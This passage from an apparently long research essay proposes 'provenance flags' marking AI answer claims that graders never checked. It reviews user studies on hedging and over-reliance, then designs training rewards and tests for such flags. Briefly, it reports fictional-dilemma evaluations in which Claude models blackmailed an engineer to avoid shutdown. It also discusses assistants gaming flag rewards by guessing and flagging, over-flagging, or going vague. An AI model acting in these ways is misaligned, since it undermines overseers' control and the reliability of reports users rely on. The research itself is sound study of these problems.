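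First-person hedges lowered readers' trust and agreement and raised their accuracy by about nine percentage points. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to less over-reliance (accepting an AI's output when it is wrong). Impersonal hedges had weaker effects on confidence, agreement and accuracy, none of them statistically significant. A provenance flag such as "No grader checked explanations of this kind" is closer to the impersonal wording, so its effects may also be weaker.

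The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. In the first-person group, people answered correctly about 76% of the time when the AI hedged and 74% when it did not. Both figures are well above the 64% in the group that saw no hedges, although the comparison is rough because they come from separate statistical models. The hedges may have worked mainly by reminding people that the system makes mistakes, as a blanket disclaimer is meant to do. If so, the experiment is better evidence for putting warnings inside answers than for attaching them to particular claims.

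The gain also depended on the AI being wrong half the time. People without the AI were right 74.2% of the time, so almost anything that sent participants to other sources was likely to help. But the diazepam warning had a 97% chance of being true. If a flag led people to replace claims that reliable with their own conclusions, and those were right only 74.2% of the time, the flag would make people less accurate.

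Hedges did lead to some checking. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. But people's reports of their own checking are unreliable. Across the three groups with AI, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64–72% of answers, but clicked a link for only 31–35%. One participant explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

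### When trust changes and answers do not

Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who has no other source to consult. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely models' answers were to be right. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors, which is a concern for fluent historical explanations that no grader can check.

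The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they analysed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matching the phrase to the model's confidence did not make their answers more accurate. Most had no expertise in the subjects, and they were told to use their own knowledge and the model's response. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

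A reader can check a flagged diazepam warning against the drug's label. A reader who sees a flag on the explanation of Prohibition's failure is closer to the position of these participants, but can still act on the flag by presenting the explanation as one view. An experiment with four fixed answers cannot record that choice.

The largest of the recent experiments, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), measured only impressions. Each of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, right or wrong, about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some also saw a label stating high or low confidence, some a percentage (85% or 30%), and some source icons, with or without a sentence about how far the sources agreed. A comparison group saw the answer alone.

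People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on a five-point scale, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong answers at 3.63. The confidence markers, which were unrelated to whether an answer was right, therefore had about the same small effect on ratings as correctness did.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again about trust. The type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference, while correctness made a very large one. This is limited evidence against indicators, because people who know an answer is wrong no longer need a clue that it might be, and users of real assistants are seldom told. The more serious limitation is that the researchers did not record whether participants would have checked the answer or acted on it.

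In one of the researchers' eight preliminary interviews, a participant took a statement of high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and concluded that she would not need to check for herself. Others took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. So some readers already take stated confidence to mean that the answer was checked. A provenance flag could correct that mistake by stating what the confidence does not cover, though readers who misunderstand "85% confident" may also misunderstand "no grader checked".

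Hedging can also make people rely on a system more. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended working hours and estimated earnings. Some versions showed a range of earnings, and one of those also replaced "you will earn" with a statement of what a driver following the schedule would earn on average. Ranges increased trust, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it by making error more visible. Hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. Drivers already knew that their income varied, so estimates that reflected this may have seemed more realistic. A flag that readers take as a sign of candour could likewise make them more willing to use the whole answer, including the parts that deserve more doubt.

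### Marks on words, steps and whole answers

A provenance flag applies to a specific claim, so it matters whether marks on parts of an answer work better than one mark on all of it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with medical questions similar to those of Kim and colleagues. They divided 192 people equally among four displays of the same answers from GPT-4o mini:

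- an answer with no information about uncertainty;
- an answer with one bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole;
- a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty;
- an answer with uncertain words shaded red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

The shaded words, the most detailed display, raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4%, when they saw no uncertainty, to 73.0%. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out, and accuracy stayed at about 65%.

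The diagram left agreement unchanged and reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link for 31.8% of answers, compared with 55.7% for people shown no uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants judged the answer's reliability from the diagram and saw less need to look elsewhere. Participants who saw the diagram were also less confident in their own answers, though their accuracy did not change significantly.

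These results count against assuming that more specific warnings make readers more careful. But the displays also differed in ways other than how finely they divided the answer. The red shading was based on the probability of each word, while the bar and the diagram used the model's stated uncertainty. The diagram also reorganised the answer into an argument, which may have made the answer look complete. A provenance flag would only give readers a reason to check a claim elsewhere, without adding an argument or an estimate of uncertainty. Whether readers would check is still untested.

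Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Provenance flags carry the same risk, because many flagged claims are true. A reader who takes the flag on the diazepam warning to mean "probably false" might drink alcohol while taking the drug.

Results on citations are mixed for similar reasons. According to Warren and colleagues' review of earlier work, sources made people more confident and seemed to make answers more credible. People who opened the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, though some over-reliance remained. Many people don't click links, and evidence shown within the answer, for instance in a drop-down panel, gets more attention. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred to see the exact passage behind a claim. For drug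 interactions, a flag with the relevant line of the drug label beneath it would probably lead to more checking than a flag alone.

### Checking in ordinary use

Participants in an experiment know they are being studied. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead examined real conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release. A language model classified the user's next message after an assistant's answer in 489,283 such pairs. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to something that could be checked, and in 28.7% of these the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

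Users were slightly more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation after a hedged answer. The ratio of such requests to acceptances was 1.10 times as high as after an unhedged answer, holding topic, model and answer length constant. For example, 10 requests per 100 acceptances would become 11. When the assistant suggested checking or confirming something, the ratio was 1.23 times as high, and disputes were more common by about the same factor.

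The study can't show that hedges caused these differences, because assistants may hedge more on questions where people would have asked for evidence anyway. It also misses most of the checking that matters here. If someone reads "I'm not sure" and then finds the answer with a search engine, the study counts them as having accepted the claim unless they come back to dispute it. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, looking up more information online was among the most common ways of checking, and asking the AI about its confidence was among the least common.

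Biswas and Lin also found that doubts cluster in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Features of an answer, including hedges and links, predicted the user's next message only a little better than chance (AUROC 0.55). The user and the topic may matter more than how the assistant words its caution.

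People also have their own ideas about which subjects are risky. In the survey, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence about health, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people were more sceptical of the medical answers regardless of the indicator. A flag on a drug claim would often confirm a doubt the reader already has. A flag would be more informative where readers wrongly assume that somebody checked the claim, as they might with a confident account of why a law failed.

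### What an unmarked claim seems to promise

Most claims in an answer would carry no flag, so the flags' effect on unflagged claims could matter as much as their effect on flagged ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people treat answers with no expression of confidence. Their 25 participants saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries and the opening words of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", but never the answer itself. They chose whether to rely on the agent or look the capital up later.

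Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time both when it expressed certainty and when it used a plain opening such as "The answer is", so an unmarked statement had the same effect as an explicit assurance. When Marvin hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. People surely look things up less often in real life, since participants only had to say they would.

In a second part, new participants played 50 rounds, scoring points and learning after each round whether they had chosen well. When Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, 97% of their choices were correct. In another version, Marvin stated five wrong answers with certainty during the first 20 rounds, and participants' accuracy fell to 76%. It recovered only to 86% in the remaining rounds, although Marvin's wording was reliable again. When Marvin instead hedged five right answers in the early rounds, accuracy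 fell to 66% but then rose to 98%.

If this carries over, leaving a flag off a false claim does more lasting damage than putting one on a true claim. But each version had only 25 participants, and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring fifth to remove people who were not trying. Marvin's hedges were also far more informative than provenance flags would be. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 76% of the flagged ones were true. A reader who looked up four flagged claims would typically find three correct, and might soon stop checking.

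Readers can also interpret the same phrase differently depending on which system uses it. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 50 participants per experiment, found that people relied less on a moderately confident phrase such as "I believe it's" when the system usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. By the same logic, a flag on one claim out of twenty should stand out more than the same flag on every sentence of a history essay. People also relied on answers about 10% more when the questions involved calculation, and on average slightly more when the system began with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" Readers would therefore weigh a flag against other cues, some of which have nothing to do with accuracy.

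#### The implied truth effect

Research on false news suggests that warning about some items can make people believe the others more. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people true and false headlines and put warnings from fact-checkers on some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But people who saw these warnings rated the false headlines without one as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did.

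In another experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. In one version, some true headlines carried a mark showing that fact-checkers had verified them.

| Labels shown | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings, plus verification marks on some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

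People who saw only warnings could not tell whether an unmarked headline had passed a check or had never been checked. The verification marks removed that ambiguity, and the implied truth effect disappeared.

Even a rational reader could believe unmarked headlines more when others carry warnings. Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers put warnings on 25 of the false ones. Of the 75 without a warning, 50 are true, so an unmarked headline now has a 67% chance of being true instead of 50%. Readers are right to believe unmarked headlines more on average, but they are also more likely to believe the 25 false ones that the fact-checkers missed.

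Provenance flags are meant to have some of this effect. In the example of 1,000 claims, 96% of the unflagged claims were true, compared with 90% overall, so readers should trust them more. The harm comes from claims the developer misclassified. A false date that should have been flagged but wasn't will seem more credible beside a flagged explanation than it would in an answer with no flags.

Clayton and colleagues (2020) did not find the effect in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*. They put "Disputed" or "Rated false" tags on some headlines and detected no change in belief in the untagged ones, whether true or false. They had fewer participants than Pennycook and colleagues and divided them among more conditions, so they may have missed a small effect. They also tested a general warning about misleading articles, which resembles a blanket disclaimer, and it reduced belief in true headlines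 as well as false ones. On this evidence, specific labels reduced belief in true headlines less than a general warning did.

The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues offers a hint about AI answers specifically, because some participants saw hedged and unhedged answers side by side. People who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time. Agreement with unhedged answers was 84.7% among people who saw impersonal hedges on other answers, as an implied truth effect would predict, but 79.5% among those who saw first-person hedges. The first-person hedges seem to have made people doubt the whole system, whereas the impersonal ones may have led them to distinguish more sharply between hedged and unhedged answers. However, Kim and colleagues did not test these differences, which are small enough to be chance.

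A developer could try the remedy that worked for headlines and also mark claims of the types that graders checked reliably. But fact-checkers examine each headline they verify, while a mark on a date would mean only that graders had judged many other dates well. Readers like the interview participant who equated confidence with verification would probably miss this difference, and a false date marked as reliable might do more harm than an unmarked one.

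### "Not evaluated" on supplement labels

Among familiar notices, the one on American dietary supplements is closest in wording to a provenance flag. Under a 1994 law, a manufacturer may claim that a product supports some function of the body, such as the immune system, without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The label must state, "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration," and add that the product is not meant to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. Manufacturers often tie the notice to particular claims with an asterisk. Like a provenance flag, the notice states that a check did not happen, without suggesting that the claim is false.

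After years of such notices, 59% of American adults in a 2002 Harris Poll wrongly believed that a government agency had to approve supplements before companies could sell them. Dodge and Kaufman (2007), in *What Makes Consumers Think Dietary Supplements Are Safe and Effective?*, found little sign that the notice changed people's views of a product's safety or effectiveness. Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed the research in 2015 and stated their conclusion in the title, *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues*.

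A developer could avoid some of the notice's weaknesses. The notice is usually in small print, and the law fixes its wording. It also appears on every supplement that makes this kind of claim, so it can't help a shopper choose between them. If an assistant flagged only some claims, readers could compare those with the unflagged ones.

A harder problem to avoid is that readers may not know what a flag means. A shopper can use "not evaluated" only if they know what the FDA would have looked for and how often such claims fail. A reader who sees "No grader checked explanations of this kind" needs to know the equivalent facts about training, and most people don't. Wording that tells readers what to do, such as "Historians disagree about this, and nobody checked this answer", might work better, but it moves away from a plain report of the training history and would need its own test.

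Even readers who understand a label may apply it too broadly. Freeze and colleagues (2021), in *Fake Claims of Fake News*, found that when a warning wrongly described accurate news as misleading, people judged the news less credible and discarded correct information. A provenance flag on a true claim would not be false, as those warnings were, but it would have the same effect on a reader who takes "not checked" as a polite way of saying "wrong".

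### Graders' dislike of hedging

The people who grade answers in training are readers too, and their reactions affect which warnings a model learns to give. Zhou and colleagues searched public collections of human preferences and found expressions of uncertainty in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of preferred ones. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. They did not favour expressions of certainty over plain statements, so the pattern is mainly a dislike of expressed doubt.

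A reward model trained on these collections had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues had it score questions about capital cities followed only by an opening phrase such as "I think it's", with no answer to judge. Plain openings averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Training a model on these scores would push it towards unmarked statements.

The reward model and the data are from 2023 or earlier, and current graders may follow rules that reward appropriate doubt. Zhou and colleagues also did not test a sentence about how graders had treated a claim. But if graders read such a sentence as another hedge, ordinary preference training would remove it, even from answers where it was accurate.

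Users' ratings could have the same effect. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges gave more correct answers than those who saw none, but were less willing to use the system again. A developer that chose between the two versions by users' ratings would have picked the one that led to more wrong answers. Impersonal hedges did not make people less willing to use the system again, so an impersonally worded flag might avoid that drop, though the same evidence suggests it might also do less to make readers careful.

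## How a model could be trained to flag unchecked claims

Graders who dislike hedges would train an assistant not to flag claims, so a developer who wants flags has to reward them deliberately. The developer can do this even for claims that nobody can check. For example, historians may not know whether Prohibition failed mainly for lack of agents, but the developer knows that its graders scored historical explanations only for clarity. If the assistant makes that claim and flags it as unchecked, the flag is correct whether or not the claim is true, and a program can score it as correct.

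Nobody appears to have published a test of such training. A procedure might run as follows:

1. The developer compiles a verification record from its training logs and from audits of its graders.
2. Software splits a set of the assistant's answers into single claims.
3. A model assigns each claim to a type in the record.
4. The developer adds flags to claims of weakly checked types and fine-tunes the assistant on the flagged answers.
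5. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes its own flags and scores higher the better they match the record.

Researchers have published methods for splitting answers, fine-tuning on automatically hedged answers and rewarding honest confidence. All of them deal with how likely a claim is to be true. The verification record, the sorting by type and the score for flags are inferences from that work.

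### Building the verification record

Training logs can show who or what graded an answer and under which instructions. They don't show how often the grader was right, so the developer also needs experts to audit a sample of the verdicts. Here are three rows of an invented record:

| Claim type | Grading in training | False claims accepted in the audit | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short arithmetic | A program recomputed the result | 0 of 400 | No |
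| Drug interactions | Raters with no medical training judged plausibility | 120 of 300 | Yes |
| Historical explanations | Raters scored clarity only | No audit possible | Yes |

The developer has to choose a limit for the third column, such as 5%. Historical explanations get a flag without a number, because they have no answer key.

Audits would take the most work. The developer can measure how often a grader accepts false claims only by testing the grader on false claims, and a grader who accepted 5% of them would still reject 59 in a row about one time in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). To show with about 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%, the developer therefore needs at least 59 false claims of each type, even if the grader makes no mistakes. If one claim in five is false, experts must check about 295 claims to find 59 false ones. For 200 claim types, that is 59,000 judgements,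 or about 4,900 hours at five minutes each.

The developer could save time by planting errors in true claims, but planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. An audit can also overstate how well graders catch errors during training, because there they usually score whole answers, and they may take more care when asked to judge a single claim.

### Splitting answers into claims

Software can already split an answer into separate claims. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini to write self-contained claims of at most 15 words, replacing each pronoun with the thing it refers to. A second model or a web search checks each claim, and the software turns the result into a probability that the claim is correct. A low probability can prompt a search for more evidence or a referral to a person.

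Such tools look for claims that someone can verify, whereas flags are meant for claims that overseers could not verify. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the accuracy of biographies claim by claim, after filtering out the subjective claims. A similar filter might discard the explanation of why Prohibition failed before anyone could flag it. Splitting the sentence into separate claims can also lose the explanation. "Congress paid for few agents" and "Prohibition failed" are both easy to check, but neither contains the disputed part, "mainly because". A splitter for flags would have to keep explanations, forecasts and judgements whole.

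A model could then assign each claim to a row of the record. Its mistakes would become wrong labels in the training data, and the assistant would learn them. People would need to assign a few hundred of the same claims by hand to measure how often the model is wrong.

### Fine-tuning on flagged answers

The closest precedent for fine-tuning is a method from October 2025 called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used it to make a model's hedges match how much its own answers vary:

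1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, software estimates the share of the other nine that don't contradict it, and treats this share as the model's confidence.
3. A fixed table turns the confidence into a phrase, such as "possible" for 40–55%, "very likely" for 80–90% and "certain" above 90%.
4. Software adds the phrase after the answer, or another model works it into the sentence.
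5. The original model trains on the hedged answers.

Eikema and colleagues scored how well a model's hedges matched its confidence from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are unrelated. OLMo2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 before training. After training, it scored 0.78 when the hedge was part of the sentence and 0.73 when it came afterwards. The untrained model scored only 0.58 when asked to express its uncertainty. The gains carried over to two other sets of questions, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

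For provenance flags, the developer could replace the repeated sampling with a lookup in the verification record. The rest of the method would suit flags well, because the model trains on its own answers with only the hedge added. If it trained on better answers written by someone else, it would learn new claims along with the flags. The results also suggest that an assistant would learn flags more easily within a sentence than as a fixed note after it, although software can find and remove a separate note more easily.

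A model's activations may reflect how much its answers vary, but probably not who graded those answers. So an assistant trained only on flagged examples might learn only that sentences about medicine tend to have flags.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Fine-tuning shows the assistant examples, and reinforcement learning then scores what it writes for itself. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model give an answer and a confidence $c$, and rewarded it with

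$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness and the second is the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model does best by stating $c = p$, and its expected reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both terms, because with the penalty alone a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. The form of the penalty also matters. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19, so the model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence, which gets 0.

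Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one passage. They removed one or both of the relevant passages from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed.

| Reward in training | Accuracy, same kind of question | ECE, same kind | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
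| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration improved greatly on the kind of question the model had practised, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other sets its calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of the model trained for correctness alone, but Damani and colleagues acknowledge that this is still high. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

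One of their mathematics experiments, which also put fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, suggests that training a model to flag claims this way could make it less accurate on other subjects. The model first trained on 500 written analyses of uncertainty. It had the best calibration of all the versions, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the version that skipped this step.

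### A score for flags

A flag needs a simpler score than a percentage, because it is either present or absent. Suppose the developer charges a penalty of $a$ for a missing flag and $b$ for a needless one. If the assistant puts the probability that a claim belongs to a weakly checked type at $u$, leaving the flag off has an expected penalty of $au$, and adding it has one of $b(1-u)$. The assistant should therefore flag the claim when

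$$u > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the assistant should flag any claim with more than a 25% chance of belonging to such a type. The formula doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Like the Brier penalty, this score can't be the only reward, because an assistant rewarded for nothing else would do best to write only sums, whose type is never in doubt.

A flag can match the record and still confuse people, and older work by Band and colleagues suggests a way to reward clarity. They had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model summarised these in one paragraph, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often. They fine-tuned Llama on the summaries and then had it write new paragraphs. A reader model used these to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability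 that the reader gave to the right answer.

The model was trained on trivia, but when it then wrote biographies of 500 people, a task it had never practised, its claims were more accurate and better calibrated than those of models trained only for factual accuracy. A developer could keep the reader but ask it which of the answer's claims belong to reliably checked types. The assistant would get more reward when the reader's guesses matched the record, and less when the reader misunderstood its flags.

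The strongest work of 2026 combines several of these steps in one model. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model breaks its answer into claims as it reasons and gives each one a probability. Training first teaches this format, then calibrates the probabilities against correctness, and finally rewards factual answers. The system can then leave out claims with low probabilities. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) adopts Damani and colleagues' reward and adds the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

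A developer adapting *Think Through Uncertainty* for flags would replace each true-or-false label with an entry from the record. The training could then include historical explanations.

### A separate network for each claim

A separate network could flag claims for the assistant. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) describes uncertainty heads, small networks attached to a finished model. A head uses the model's internal signals to estimate whether each claim is a hallucination, without changing the model or its answers. It learns from hallucinations that annotators have marked, and it also worked well on unfamiliar subjects and in other languages. In *Gaokerena* (2026), Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues built their own heads for two small Persian medical models, though they consider neither model good enough for clinical use.

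A developer could train a head on claim types instead of marked errors, so the annotators would not need to know which claims were true. This probably wouldn't be worth the trouble, because a program that reads only the finished text could probably sort claims by type just as well. The head would do better only if weak grading had left a trace in the activations. With either tool, the assistant's other training could not change the flags, which matters for one of the failures below.

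### How the training could fail

#### Flagging everything

Suppose 30% of an assistant's claims need flags, and the penalty is 3 for a missing flag, 1 for a needless one and 0 for a correct one. The average penalty per claim is 0.9 if the assistant flags nothing and 0.7 if it flags everything, so an assistant that hasn't yet learned to tell which claims need flags would do better to flag them all. In a history essay where 90% of the claims need flags, flagging everything brings an average penalty of only 0.1 per claim, so the assistant has little to gain from identifying the claims that don't need them.

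The developer could set the penalty for a needless flag at 3, the same as for a missed one. Flagging everything in the mixed case would then incur an average penalty of 2.1 per claim, but the assistant would flag a claim only when $u$ was above 50%, so it would miss more of the claims that need flags. The developer could instead score each claim type separately and average the results, so that a few sums count as much as many explanations. However, the scores for rare types would be noisy because they would rest on very few claims.

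#### Flags as cover

If graders forgive a mistake because it is flagged, the assistant can earn more reward by guessing and flagging than by working the answer out. To prevent this, the developer could remove the flags before grading the answer and score them separately against the record, much as OpenAI scores a confession separately from the answer. This requires a second round of scoring and doesn't discourage carelessness in claims that no grader can judge, since those get the same reward with or without a flag.

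The assistant could also become vague. Band and colleagues found that one version of their model was surprisingly accurate, which they attributed to its less precise claims. Eikema and colleagues used a check that could help detect this. They sampled 20 answers to each question before and after training, grouped them by meaning and measured how much the mix had shifted. A developer could do the same with explanations, though someone would have to judge whether changes in long answers were for the worse.

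#### Later training that removes the flags

Developers keep training their assistants, so raters who dislike hedges could teach a model to stop flagging unchecked claims. Hiding the flags from raters would prevent this, but the raters then couldn't report confusing or misplaced flags.

The developer could instead train the model to flag claims as the last stage of training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a method called ReDoubt that uses this order for confidence, starting with a model already trained for accuracy and then rewarding honest confidence. With flags, the developer would have to repeat the last stage after every update. If a separate program added the flags, training the assistant further could not remove them, but the developer would have to maintain a second system and check that it still sorted the new model's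 claims correctly.

#### A record that is out of date

Suppose pharmacists replace the untrained raters of drug claims in March. An assistant released in February still needs its existing flags on those claims. One released in June may not, but if it learned from two million scores by the old raters and 20,000 by the pharmacists, it is unclear what its record should contain. Each version of the assistant therefore needs its own record, showing what share of its grading came from each method.

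An assistant that had memorised the record would need retraining whenever a row changed. The developer could instead put the record in the assistant's instructions and train the assistant on many invented records, so that the same sentence about diazepam needs a flag under one record and none under another. Only an assistant that consulted the record would score well. This would make the instructions longer in every conversation, and the assistant would follow a mistaken record as readily as a correct one.

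### Would the habit spread to new types of claim?

No record will list every type of claim. An assistant that has learned to flag claims about drug interactions and historical explanations will also get questions about tax law and boat repair. It might have learned to flag any claim that lacks a reliable check, or to flag only claims about medicine and history.

Anthropic's experience with another kind of training suggests a real danger that a model would learn the narrower lesson. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also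 reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

Training on dilemmas so close to the test lowered the score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The researchers got better results from conversations in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These conversations worked as well on the test as the largest set of dilemmas resembling it, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and did better in a broader assessment.

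If the same holds for flags, the training examples should include the reason for each flag, such as that graders scored explanations of this kind only for clarity, and should cover varied situations, including users who ask how far to trust an answer. Both changes take little work compared with the audits. However, unlike refusing to blackmail someone, which is a matter of values, flagging a claim depends partly on knowing a fact about the graders.

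Kutasov and colleagues also studied how to teach a model new facts, using the contents of Claude's constitution, and found that documents written like ordinary pretraining text worked better than questions and answers. They suspect that a model trained on answers full of unfamiliar information may learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about that subject. A verification record would also be unfamiliar information, so a developer might get better results by training the model on documents that describe the grading before training it on flagged answers.

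The benefits of the document training lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. If raters dislike hedges, reinforcement learning on their ratings would push the model away from flagging unchecked claims.

Other work from Anthropic gives mixed evidence on how well alignment training generalizes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, reported better results on ten specific problems, including deception and sycophancy. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce each problem, and the best methods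 also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks could already measure. Flagging the types of claim listed in a verification record would also be measurable, because the record serves as an answer key. The record has no answer for types it omits, so the developer would have to give the assistant a rule for them. The cautious rule is to flag every claim whose type has no row in the record, but with a short record the assistant would then flag most of what it writes. Broad rows such as "all other causal explanations" would leave fewer types missing, but they would also group well-checked claims with badly checked ones.

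## How to test whether the flags are true and useful

An assistant's flags could match its verification record exactly and still help nobody, because the record might be wrong, the flagged claims might be as accurate as the rest, or readers might ignore the flags. Five experiments would together cover these possibilities. Nobody appears to have run any of them on provenance flags, so the designs are inferences from published work on related questions.

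### Comparing the flags with the record

The experiment that needs the fewest resources tests whether the assistant's flags match its record. Researchers collect new answers, split them into claims and have people assign each claim to a row in the record. Precision is the share of the assistant's flags that the record supports, and recall is the share of claims needing a flag that got one. In an earlier example, an assistant flagged 95 of the 100 claims that needed it and 45 that did not, so its recall was 95% and its precision was 68% (95 of 140).

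Flagging every claim would give perfect recall, but in this example it would cut precision to 10%. A stronger baseline is a short program that flags every sentence containing a medical or historical term. If the assistant does no better than that program, the developer might as well use the program. The comparison should include types of claim that were missing from the training examples, because an assistant could do well on familiar types by memorising topics.

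The people who sort the claims should not see the flags. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends using several raters for subjective labels and hiding both the tool's output and the expected result from them. Someone who sees that the diazepam warning was flagged may be more likely to sort that warning into a weakly graded type.

Comparing flags with a record is useful only if the record is accurate, so the record must be audited too. According to *Veritas* (2026), which examines programs that grade AI agents, neither a grader's source code nor leaderboard scores can establish that it is reliable. Researchers have to test it on answers whose correctness they know independently. They can make difficult wrong answers by removing one step from a correct solution or slightly changing one value.

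*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports the kind of figures a record needs, from a comparison of a grading program with a blinded human review of 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs. The program accepted two invalid outputs and rejected two valid ones. This result is compatible with an underlying false-acceptance rate from about 0.2% to 7%, so a developer with a limit of 5% would need a larger sample.

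### Exchanging the graded claim types

An assistant might flag drug claims because it learned how graders had treated them, or only because drug claims seem difficult. Researchers could find out which by training two copies of a small model. For the first copy, graders check dates against reference works and score drug claims only for clarity. For the second, pharmacists check the drug claims and graders score dates only for clarity. If the flags reflect training, the first copy should flag drug claims and the second should flag dates.

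For copy $i$, let $u_i$ be the share of claims it flags in its unchecked type and $g_i$ the share in its checked type. The exchange score is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(u_1 - g_1) + (u_2 - g_2)\right]$$

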